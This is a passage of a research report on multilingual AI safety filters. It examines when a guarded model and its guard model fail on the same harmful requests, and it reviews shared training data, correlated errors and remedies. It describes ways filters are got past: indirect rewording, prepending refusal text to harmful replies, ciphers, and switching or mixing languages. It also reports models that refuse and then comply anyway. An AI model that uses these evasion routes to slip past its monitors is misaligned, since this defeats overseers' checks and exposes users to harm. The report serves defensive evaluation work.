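The missing study would use one set of harmful requests, with closely matched harmless ones, in each language. Researchers would send each request to the unfiltered model several times and run the filter on the requests and the replies. For each language, they would publish the filter's false-positive rate and counts of the four outcomes described earlier, with a separate row for replies that neither help nor refuse.

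Much of the data needed to check whether models and filters fail on the same requests already exists. Zhang and colleagues have released the responses from their ten-language study, so someone would only have to run a filter on the 3,150 MultiJail requests behind them and match its verdicts to the responses. MultiJail's known faults would limit the result, but the comparison would still be the first of its kind. The AfriGuard team may need to do even less, since they have already run both filters and models on their dataset and could match the results by request.

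Collecting enough answered requests in each language is harder. Estimating a filter's miss rate on answered requests to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 of them. If a model answers 10% of harmful requests, the test would therefore require about 1,000 harmful requests per language, twice the number in AfriGuard's test set.

People who speak the language also have to read the replies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes models that warned the user or refused outright, then carried out the harmful request. A search for refusal phrases would count those replies as refusals. An automated judge might do better, but GPT-4.1 agreed with native speakers on only 57% of the Amharic replies in Akinode and colleagues' study. If the judge misreads the same replies as the filter, joint failures of the model and filter will be missed.

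## Is shared training data the cause?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether shared training data makes a model and its filter fail on the same requests. It is a plausible cause because developers often train the two on related material, but other explanations fit much of the evidence equally well.

### What a model and its filter can share

Most guard models start out as general language models. The link between a filter and the model it guards is closest when both started from the same one, because both then inherit what it learned, along with its weakness in some languages. Even models from different companies were probably trained on much of the same web text.

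The other links come from safety training. A model and its filter may learn from the same labelled examples, or from different examples labelled by the same language model. Many developers also produce their non-English examples by machine-translating English ones, so any harm missing from the English set is also missing from the translations.

Meta's Llama 3 and its safety filter, Llama Guard 3, are linked in several ways. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama Guard 3 is Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to classify text. Its training data includes examples collected for Llama 3's safety training. Llama 3 also labelled some of the responses and helped clean the dataset. Meta does not say how many examples the model and filter share.

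Alibaba's model and filter are at least as closely related. The Qwen Team built the filter from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3. It labeled the training data by combining votes from several Qwen models, then used Qwen3-32B to correct the labels. Because safety-trained models rarely produce unsafe responses, the team generated many of them with an older Qwen model that had no safety training. It used Alibaba's translation system to translate examples into other languages.

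A model and a filter from different developers can also share training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the training data for the Allen Institute's models in unusual detail. The data include 3.88 billion tokens of mathematics that Qwen3 rewrote and reading questions that Qwen2.5 wrote. An Olmo 3 model filtered by Qwen3Guard would therefore have been trained partly on text from the filter's own model family, though mathematics is an unlikely source of shared mistakes about harm.

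| | Llama 3 and Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3 and Qwen3Guard | Olmo 3 and Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same underlying model** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Overlapping web text** | Yes, through the underlying model | Yes, through the underlying model | Probably, but the amount is unknown |
| **Same safety examples** | Some, amount undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown, because Qwen3Guard's data is not public |
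| **Labels from the same language models** | Llama 3 labelled some of the filter's data | Qwen models labelled the filter's data | Qwen models labelled the filter's data and wrote some of Olmo 3's text |
| **Machine-translated safety data** | Undisclosed | In the filter's data; undisclosed for the model | In the filter's data |

A filter can also help train the model it later guards. The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as a reward when training Qwen3-4B to be safer. This discourages harmful answers that the filter flags, but not those it misses. If Qwen3Guard then guards the same model, it may miss a large share of the harmful answers that remain. The Qwen Team judged the trained model with other systems to avoid an inflated score. When the model answered harmful prompts without a reasoning step, one of these systems, Qwen3-235B, still rated 13.5% of the replies unsafe. The Qwen Team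 does not report how many of those unsafe replies Qwen3Guard catches.

### One dataset behind several filters

Separate developers often train their filters on the same examples. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced both a filter and its dataset, WildGuardMix. GPT-4 generated many of the prompts and labelled most of the responses. In a check of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the majority human label for 92% of prompts but only 82% of responses. People also disagree about these responses, so some of the mismatches are probably not errors.

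Other developers then reused the labels. *GLiGuard* uses them unchanged, describes them as human-annotated, and adds finer categories from GPT-4.1. The PolyGuard team translated the dataset, and the multilingual version of *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) was trained on 1.06 million examples from PolyGuard's collection. A mistake GPT-4 made in 2024 could therefore reach filters from four teams, in up to 17 languages.

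Some human-written prompts also appear in more than one filter's training data. WildGuardMix includes some from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) reports that Llama Guard's English data consists of labelled Llama 2 and Llama 3 replies to prompts from the same dataset. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) reports that WildGuard was built on Mistral-7B. WildGuard therefore shares some prompts with Llama Guard but not its underlying model.

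Shared data can also help, as when a filter is trained on the guarded model's harmful replies, which are the kind of text it needs to catch. The overlap is a problem only when the shared examples contain an error or omit something important.

### Do related models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on Hugging Face's multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on Helm's. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

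Related models agreed more often. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with another 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 points more agreement, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models.

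Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. An undisclosed common origin would explain this match, so models from different companies may be related.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar two models were across all their answers, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. They compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

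Goel and colleagues' second experiment is closer to an output filter's job. Nine models judged other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Goel and colleagues stress that these are correlations. To show cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

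### Does a filter from another family help?

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked how much a company would gain by choosing a checker from a different model family. They tested 15 open models on judging whether statements were true, a yes-or-no task that resembles filtering more than multiple-choice questions do. They used simple classifiers that read each model's activations to count how often two models both accepted a false statement. As in the phi formula, they then split that rate into the product of the two error rates and an extra amount due to correlation.

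With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

This is partly because two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, switching families still lowered the correlation, but the joint error rate fell by about one point with the first classifier and not at all with the second. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn far more by testing a specific pair of models than by checking who made them.

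Gorbett and colleagues also ran a small test of data overlap, training the two classifiers in each pair on separate halves of the data instead of the same examples. The correlation fell by 0.043 for one type and did not fall for the other, and joint errors hardly changed. However, the halves came from the same datasets, so any flaw common to a whole dataset would affect both classifiers. The underlying models also stayed the same.

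### From exam questions to filters

These results are only indirect evidence about filters. Wrong exam answers usually come from missing knowledge or bad reasoning. A guarded model that answers a harmful request may detect the harm and still comply, so its failure need not resemble a filter's misclassification. Filters have also had extra training in classification, which may change the mistakes they make.

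Kim and colleagues' measure does not apply to filters. When two filters are both wrong about a harmful request, both have labelled it safe, so they necessarily agree. The useful measure for filters is how often both are wrong on the same item.

Karne's study provides a rough test with real filters because it ran Qwen3Guard behind both Gemma and Qwen3-32B. If shared lineage made failures coincide, Qwen3Guard's misses should correlate more strongly with Qwen3-32B's answers than with Gemma's. On the indirect requests, the published figures imply the opposite, with a phi of about 0.13 for Qwen3-32B and 0.30 for Gemma. Llama Guard 3, which has no known relation to either model, had a phi of about 0.27 with Qwen3-32B and 0.31 with Gemma. The test covers only one related pair, and the two guarded models differ in many other ways, but it provides no evidence that lineage has a strong effect.

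Meta used Llama Guard 3 to check both the prompts and the replies of Llama 3 405B in eight languages. In English, the prompt check removed 76% of the harmful replies, the reply check removed 75%, and the two together removed 86%. If their misses were independent, 6% of the harmful replies would have got past both, but 14% did. In Thai, 49% got past both, compared with 35% expected, and the other six languages show the same pattern. The two checks therefore miss many of the same cases, which may be because they use the same filter or because some cases are hard for any filter.

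In the same figures, Llama Guard 3's recall on harmful replies from a related model ranges from 86% in English to 48% in Italian. The filter also seems to be stricter in English, where it doubled the system's refusal rate on harmless prompts, compared with increases of between 27% and 62% in other languages. Meta did not run an unrelated filter on the same replies, so the figures don't show whether the filter's relation to the model made any difference.

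The clearest sign that the underlying model matters is that all eight of Du and colleagues' classifiers built on Qwen3.8 were unusually weak in Tamil. A guarded model also built on Qwen3.8 would probably have the same weakness, but the researchers did not test one.

### A flaw that filters learned from their data

Some filters treat refusal language as a sign that a response is safe, which Feng and colleagues trace to the training data. WildGuardMix contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, another dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". The imbalance arises because developers usually collect safe responses from models that refuse and harmful ones from models without safety training, so their data has almost no responses that refuse and then help anyway.

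To test whether filters learned this pattern, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal to the beginning of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. As a control, they added neutral sentences instead. The table shows how many of 282 harmful responses a filter flagged without the added text but passed with at least one of three versions of it.

| Filter | Training data | Passed after a refusal | Passed after a neutral sentence |
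|---|---|---|---|
| **WildGuard 7B** | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| **GuardReasoner 1B** | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| **GuardReasoner 8B** | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| **Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B** | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| **Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B** | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 additional safe responses, many of which explain a risk or suggest an alternative instead of only refusing. The added refusals hardly affected the two filters trained on this data. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is not public, also passed some of the altered responses. Their smallest versions passed 18% and 9% respectively, while their 8-billion-parameter versions passed about 6%.

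This is the best-documented case of a data flaw that seems to have caused the same error in several filters. It is not a controlled experiment, because the filters differ in their underlying models and training methods as well as their data. A stricter test would be to retrain WildGuard with harmful responses that contain refusals and check whether the error disappears.

Feng and colleagues did not test PolyGuard, GLiGuard or HaloGuard 2.0. All three were trained on WildGuardMix or translations of it, so they may have the same weakness. Translation would carry any accidental pattern from the English data collection into many other languages.

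The filter's flaw can cause joint failures even if the guarded model never learned it. When a model refuses a harmful request and then carries it out anyway, the filter misses the harmful content because it trusts the refusal. Training the filter on a completely separate dataset would not help if that dataset had the same imbalance.

### How far do filters agree with one another?

If shared web text or training practices gave all filters the same blind spots, their verdicts should be broadly alike. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three filters, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, on about 300,000 English sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or regional origin. They measured agreement between the filters with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

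MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed most, with a score of 0.60, although they come from different developers and have different underlying models (MD-Judge's is Mistral-7B). Llama Guard 3 scored 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Stranisci and colleagues attribute this difference in agreement to the developers' definitions of harm. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on 13 categories from a published taxonomy of AI hazards, including intellectual property and privacy, and added one for the abuse of code interpreters. Among sentences that four common web-text filters had let through, more than two thirds of Llama Guard 3's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy.

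MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard also tracked individual words closely, each with a kappa of about 0.50 against a simple list of sexual terms that developers use to clean web text. Llama Guard's kappa was 0.25. All three filters, like the word list, flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people.

Filters can agree in their verdicts without missing the same harmful content. The audited sentences were not requests to a chatbot, and human annotators would have kept 91% of the flagged ones they reviewed, so much of the agreement is on false positives. The audit does show that filters can have much in common without sharing a developer or underlying model, and that different definitions of harm can make them disagree.

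### Three explanations and what they predict

Shared training data is one of three main explanations for why a model and its filter fail on the same inputs. The others are that some inputs are hard for any system, and that the model and filter both rely on the same surface cues, such as alarming words.

| Explanation | Pairs that should fail together most | Requests they should fail on | Effect of training the filter on separate data |
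|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared data** | Pairs with the same underlying model, examples or labels | Those affected by errors or gaps in the common material, even if other systems handle them well | Fewer joint failures, even if the filter is no more accurate overall |
| **Hard inputs** | All pairs, whether related or not | Those that most other systems also get wrong | Little, unless the new data makes those inputs easier |
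| **Surface cues** | Pairs that rely on the same cue | Those where the cue is misleading, so rewording them changes the result | Little, if the new data teaches the same cue |

Difficulty explains why unrelated systems still fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. It also accounts for a substantial part of the overlap in the stacks of safeguards that Yang and Alotaibi and Ahmed tested. But it does not easily explain why models from the same family have more strongly correlated errors, or why filters trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train rely so much more on refusals as a sign of safety than those trained on Aegis 2.0.

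The evidence for surface cues is more direct, because researchers have changed the cues and observed the effect. When requests were reworded, Gemma answered more of them and filters missed more of them. Adding refusals also changed filters' verdicts, even though the harmful text stayed the same. However, filters may have learned these cues from flaws in shared training data, so evidence for cues is not evidence against shared data as the cause.

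Gaps in training data can also make an input difficult. If the safety examples for both the model and the filter leave out Zulu, both systems have the same gap, and keeping their datasets separate would not fill it.

### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test the effect of shared data by training several models and filters, then testing every model with every filter. They would need two underlying models from different families, A and B, and two sets of safety examples, 1 and 2. The sets would contain different requests, with labels from different sources. Researchers would train one guarded model and one filter from each combination (A1, A2, B1 and B2), making four of each.

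This gives 16 pairs. Four share both the underlying model and the examples, four share only the model, four share only the examples, and four share neither. For example, filter A1 shares both with guarded model A1 and neither with guarded model B2. Each filter appears once in each group, and its threshold, recall and false-positive rate on a common test set stay the same, so differences in filter accuracy can't explain differences between the groups. Each guarded model also appears once in each group, which balances how often the models answer.

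The relevant measure is the filters' miss rate on harmful requests that the guarded model answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that filters miss 20% of all harmful requests. On the answered ones, the miss rate is 30% if the guarded model and its filter share neither an underlying model nor training examples, 31% if they share only the examples, 38% if they share only the model, and 39% if they share both. Sharing the model then adds eight points, and sharing the examples adds one. The ten-point rise in pairs that share neither would have to come mainly from the requests' difficulty, surface cues, or web text that the two systems have in common. Detecting an eight-point difference would take roughly 550 answered requests per group.

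Several additions would make the results easier to interpret:

- **Labels:** Relabelling the same requests with a different language model would show whether the labels matter separately from the requests.
- **Web text:** A and B differ in architecture as well as in what they have read. Pretraining small models of one design on separate halves of an open collection of text would isolate the effect of the text.
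- **Wording and difficulty:** Each request could appear in several wordings, and systems outside the experiment could provide an estimate of its difficulty.
- **Language:** Researchers could leave Swahili out of set 1, set 2 or both. If joint failures in Swahili depend on whether both sets lack it, and not on whether the model and filter use the same set, the cause is a shared gap.

### How strong is the causal case?

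Training data shapes what a filter misses. When Karne changed only a filter's training examples, the filter caught far more of the requests that Gemma answers. Meta's and Alibaba's papers also show that real models and filters share much of their training material. But nobody has shown that this overlap makes a filter worse at catching the model's failures than an equally accurate filter without the overlap.

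The indirect evidence suggests that shared lineage has some effect, but probably a modest one compared with the differences between individual pairs. A filter from another company may be a better choice because it is more accurate or defines harm differently, but its separate origin is weak evidence that it fails independently of the model.

For low-resource languages, missing training data is a better-supported cause of these blind spots than shared training data. Meta found that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages, and that the amount of safety data in each language strongly affected Llama 3's behaviour.

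## What reduces shared failures across languages?

A remedy reduces joint failures only if it catches harmful requests that the guarded model answers and the existing filter misses. Researchers should test this by counting joint failures before and after the change, at the same false-positive rate. Karne's experiment with retraining on matched wordings came close to this test, but only in English. The multilingual studies report accuracy instead, so we can only infer how each remedy would affect joint failures.

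### Training the filter on more languages

*CREST* trains a small filter meant for 100 languages on 13 of them. To choose the 13, it ran translated sentences in all 100 languages through XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and sorted the languages into eight groups with similar activations. It then picked one or two well-resourced languages from each group, translated an English safety dataset of 30,000 examples into them, and trained a filter with about half a billion parameters. Training in Hindi, for example, should then also help in Marathi.

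CREST's average F1 across six tests was 86.3 in English. In 11 low-resource languages it had not trained on, the average ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese. However, some of the six tests, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so they can't measure false positives. JBB-Behaviors, as published, pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones, so a filter that flagged everything would get an F1 of 66.7. On this test, CREST scored 78.1 in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai. The developers report neither recall nor the false-positive rate, so the low scores could mean missed harmful requests, too many false positives or both.

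CREST's developers machine-translated both the training data and the non-English tests. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of naturally occurring text, CREST's F1 was only 56.8, compared with 75.7 for PolyGuard. CREST's main advantage is that it runs more than ten times as fast as large guard models.

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter on every language they wanted to cover. They used Google Translate to produce about 25,000 training examples in each of ten Indic languages, added English, and fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B. The average F1 on prompts was 0.88, and the Indic languages scored only 0.012 below English. In six related languages without training data, F1 ranged from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali. Direct training seems to help, although CREST's developers found little benefit in Assamese, where a filter trained on Assamese scored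 84.7, compared with 83.9 for one trained on Hindi.

IndicGuard's reported false-positive rate of 0% is not credible. It comes from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, but the published percentages fit a count in which 449 of the 450 prompts were labelled unsafe. The 0% was therefore calculated from one prompt. The same percentages imply that the filter flagged 263 prompts. At most 200 of those can be unsafe, so it flagged at least 63 safe ones, or 25% of the safe prompts.

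IndicGuard's test also leaves out Hindi in Latin letters, a common way of writing the language, because Google Translate produces Hindi in the Devanagari script. Sabadin and colleagues found that other guard models could hardly classify Hindi in Latin letters.

Adding languages to a filter's training data does not necessarily make the examples more varied. Aegis is a family of English safety datasets from NVIDIA. CREST and OmniGuard (a filter discussed below) were both trained on translations of Aegis, and IndicGuard uses its harm categories, so these filters may share some of the same gaps.

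A filter can also learn to treat a language as a sign of harm if most of its examples in that language are harmful. As a precaution, *HaloGuard 1.0* includes both harmful and harmless prompts in each of 46 languages. Karne's results with indirect wording suggest that this balance matters.

Developers can instead train the guarded model to refuse in more languages, but the choice of training data can make the model's failures depend on the filter's. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* started from a small Llama model with its refusals disabled. Training in 12 European languages cut its rate of harmful answers from 59% to 3.5%, compared with 10% for Meta's original model. But the researchers used only prompts that both Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard had flagged, so they trained the model to refuse what those filters already catch. The same two filters scored the answers,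 with a third model deciding when they disagreed, so a harmful answer that both missed counted as safe. If a company put Llama Guard 3 behind this model, the model might give far fewer harmful answers, but the filter would probably catch a smaller share of those that remained.

### Translating requests before screening

A company can also translate each request into English and run an English filter on the translation, while the guarded model reads the original. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tested this on toxic comments written by people in 17 languages. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier ranked comments better than the best original-language classifier that had not trained on similar data. Translation did better in only three of the seven languages that had a classifier trained on similar data.

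Choosing the best of many combinations favours translation somewhat, but with one classifier fixed, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. The benefit was greatest in languages with plenty of online text and good translation systems, so translation may help least in the languages where filters are weakest.

The results were more encouraging when a language model judged the comments. Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate on translated comments than on the originals in six of seven low-resource languages. Guard models are also language models, so this result may be more relevant. But the study used toxic comments rather than requests to a chatbot, and it does not report false-positive rates.

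Translating requests into English means the filter doesn't need to understand the original language, but the translator can also fail. In an audit of machine-translated harmful requests, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* found that the harmful intent survived in 93.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the language. These requests were translated out of English, while screening requires translation into English. If a translator lost the harmful intent in 6.4% of requests, even a perfect English filter would miss those requests.

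In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), a native speaker checked 19 harmful prompts that GPT-4o had accepted after machine translation into Latvian, and found that the translation had made two of them harmless. GPT-4o received the harmless versions, so its answers did no damage. In a screening system that translates prompts only for the filter, the same error would give the filter a harmless version while the guarded model received the harmful original.

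*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that errors are especially likely in dialects and in messages that mix languages. It also warns that translators can add toxic content as well as hide it. Added toxic content would cause false positives.

Translators that are general-purpose language models may refuse to translate harmful text. If the system passes the refusal to the filter, the filter has nothing harmful to detect. Meta's researchers found that extra training on translation reduced refusals in every language but improved classification mostly in well-resourced ones. A company could treat a refusal to translate as a reason to flag the request. But if the translator is closely related to the guarded model, it will probably refuse many of the same requests, and flagging requests that the guarded model already refuses prevents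 few joint failures.

Translation also takes time and money. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) measured the cost of translating every question with GPT-4.1 before a small model answered it. Translation cost about $1.84 per thousand questions, nearly half of the total cost. At that price, translating ten million requests a day would cost $18,400. Each question took 12 seconds on average, but this includes the small model's reasoning, so it does not show how much delay a filter would add.

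### Setting a threshold for each language

If a filter usually ranks harmful requests above harmless ones in a language but scores both lower than in English, a separate threshold for that language can catch many of the harmful requests it would otherwise miss. The company collects harmless messages in that language, chooses an acceptable false-positive rate and sets the threshold to match. It then needs labelled harmful requests in the same language to check recall.

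Data from *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) suggest when this would work. They tested 19 guards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. They changed only the user's instruction, which they translated into five languages.

Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 5.0 percentage points more harmless actions with instructions in Amharic than in English, and slightly more harmful ones. A higher threshold could probably undo most of that change. Nemotron Nano 9B's recall instead fell from 54.0% to 46.6%, while its false-positive rate fell only from 17.2% to 15.8%. If we assume bell-shaped scores, as in the earlier calculation for Llama Guard 4, lowering the threshold until false positives returned to 17.2% would raise recall only to about 49%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest separate thresholds as a candidate for guards that block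 too much, but did not test them.

Setting a low false-positive rate accurately takes many examples. Du and colleagues needed only 200 labelled examples per language, but their target was 95% accuracy on accepted answers. With a target of 1% false positives, only about two of 200 harmless messages would score above the threshold. Even with 1,000 harmless messages, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

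Using a separate filter threshold for each language adds almost no delay, but the system has to identify the language first, and messages that mix languages may get the wrong threshold. Separate thresholds also don't change how the filter ranks requests within each language. If the filter gives indirect requests low scores and the guarded model tends to answer them, many joint failures will remain unless the company accepts far more false positives.

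### Reading the guarded model's activations

A filter that reads the guarded model's activations can use everything that model has learned about a language. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) built one for Llama-3.3-70B. They found the layer where an English sentence and its translation produce the most similar activations, compared with unrelated sentences. They then trained a small classifier on that layer's activations, using 2,800 English examples and their translations.

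The 73 languages that OmniGuard covers include 20 ciphers, such as English with each letter shifted along the alphabet. Its classifier was trained on about half of the 73.

| Filter | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OmniGuard** | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| **PolyGuard** | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| **Llama Guard 3** | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |

These are average accuracies, mostly on test sets that contain only harmful requests. On the four sets that clearly mix toxic and harmless text, OmniGuard's accuracy was between 69% and 77%, and PolyGuard's was one to three percentage points higher. OmniGuard's lead in low-resource languages may therefore come partly from flagging more text overall, including harmless text. Verma and colleagues do not report its false-positive rate by language.

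OmniGuard adds negligible delay. Once Llama had processed the text, OmniGuard took 0.04 seconds to classify a test set of 520 harmful prompts, compared with 87 seconds for Llama Guard 3. To use this method, a company needs access to the model's activations, and it would normally have to retrain the classifier when it changes the model.

OmniGuard tends to work better in languages that Llama understands better. This may do little harm, because the classifier would fail mostly in languages where the model can't give useful help. The risk is greater in languages the model understands well. If the model answers a request because its activations barely represent the harm, a classifier that reads those activations may miss it too, as Karne found in English.

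Aziz and colleagues' recalibration suggests that activations in low-resource languages can contain useful information that the model does not act on. Measuring how much this information helps would require running OmniGuard on harmful requests that Llama-3.3-70B answers in each language.

### Stricter handling for poorly covered languages

A company can identify the language of each request and, for poorly covered languages, apply a stricter threshold or send the request to a larger model or a human reviewer. It could also have the guarded model give only general information on dangerous subjects in those languages.

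The amount of online text in a language is a poor basis for this rule. Zhang and colleagues found that some models give unsafe answers most often in English. Filters also differ in which languages they handle poorly. A better rule would use the measured rate at which the specific model and filter fail together, and the company would have to update it whenever either changes.

The *AfriGuard* tests suggest that a larger model is often a better judge than a small guard model. But a model can give consistent verdicts across languages without understanding the request in each one. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical verdicts in English and the other five languages, and it gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the user's instruction. It could apparently reach them from the rest of the agent's record, which was in English. The result therefore does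 not show that Gemini would recognise a harmful request in Amharic.

Human review is the slowest option. Suppose a service receives ten million harmless requests a day, and 1% of them are in poorly covered languages. If a strict threshold flags 10% of those, reviewers have 10,000 more messages to read each day. At 500 messages each, that would take 20 people who know the languages. Users would have to wait for an answer, or the company would review the exchange after any harm had been done.

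Stricter handling could greatly reduce joint failures in the chosen languages, but no study here measured by how much. It burdens everyone who uses those languages, including the great majority with harmless requests. It also gives people with harmful aims a reason to mix languages or switch to one with looser handling, so the system again depends on identifying the language correctly.

### How the remedies compare

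| Remedy | Weakness it can reduce | New or remaining dependence | Effect on false positives | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More training languages** | The filter knows too little of the language | Gaps in the English data behind the translations | Can rise if harmless examples are scarce | None for a filter of the same size |
| **Translation** | The filter can't read the original | The translator's errors and refusals | Unknown for harmful requests | One translation per request |
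| **Separate thresholds** | Harmful requests score too low in one language | Language identification | The company chooses the rate | Almost none |
| **Activations** | The filter understands less than the model | Harm that the model itself fails to register | Not reported by language | Almost none |
| **Stricter handling** | Any known weakness in the chosen languages | Language identification | Likely to rise most | From a fraction of a second to hours |

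Separate thresholds are the easiest remedy to try because they need no new model. If the filter ranks requests poorly, the company needs one of the other remedies. None of the five remedies is designed to fix a weakness that exists in every language, such as failing to detect indirect requests. Retraining on matched wordings has better evidence for fixing that kind of weakness, and rule layers can add a different kind of check where suitable rules exist.

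### Choosing a second filter

A second filter should catch what the first one misses, but companies often compare filters by recall. Suppose a company tests 1,000 harmful requests in Swahili. The guarded model answers 200 of them, and the existing filter misses 120 of those 200, leaving 120 joint failures. The company can add filter A or filter B, each of which would cause the same number of extra false positives.

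| | Existing filter alone | With filter A | With filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Added filter's recall on all 1,000 requests** | – | 80% | 65% |
| **Answered requests the added filter misses** | – | 100 | 110 |
| **Joint failures that remain** | 120 | 100 | 66 |

Filter A is more accurate than filter B, both overall and on the answered requests. But the existing filter also misses all 100 of the answered requests that A misses, so adding A prevents only 20 joint failures. B misses 110 answered requests, but the existing filter also misses only 66 of them, the number expected if the two filters' misses on answered requests are independent. Adding B prevents 54 joint failures, almost three times as many as adding A.

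OmniGuard and PolyGuard might complement each other in this way, since OmniGuard did better in low-resource languages and PolyGuard in high-resource ones. In low-resource languages, OmniGuard missed an average of about 14% of harmful requests and PolyGuard about 21%. If their misses were independent, about 3% of harmful requests would get past both. If PolyGuard missed everything that OmniGuard missed, 14% would, and adding PolyGuard would not help. Verma and colleagues do not report how much the misses overlap, or how many of the missed requests Llama would answer.

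### What developers should report for each language

For each language, and for each version of the model and filter, a developer should publish:

- how many harmful requests it tested, and how many the guarded model answered, refused or failed to understand
- how many of the answered requests the filter missed
- the false-positive rate at the threshold in actual use, measured on harmless requests about the same subjects
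- how many joint failures remain after each added safeguard, with the overall false-positive rate held constant
- who wrote or translated the test requests, whether native speakers checked them, and which scripts and language mixtures they cover
- the added delay, and the share of harmless requests sent to stricter handling or human review
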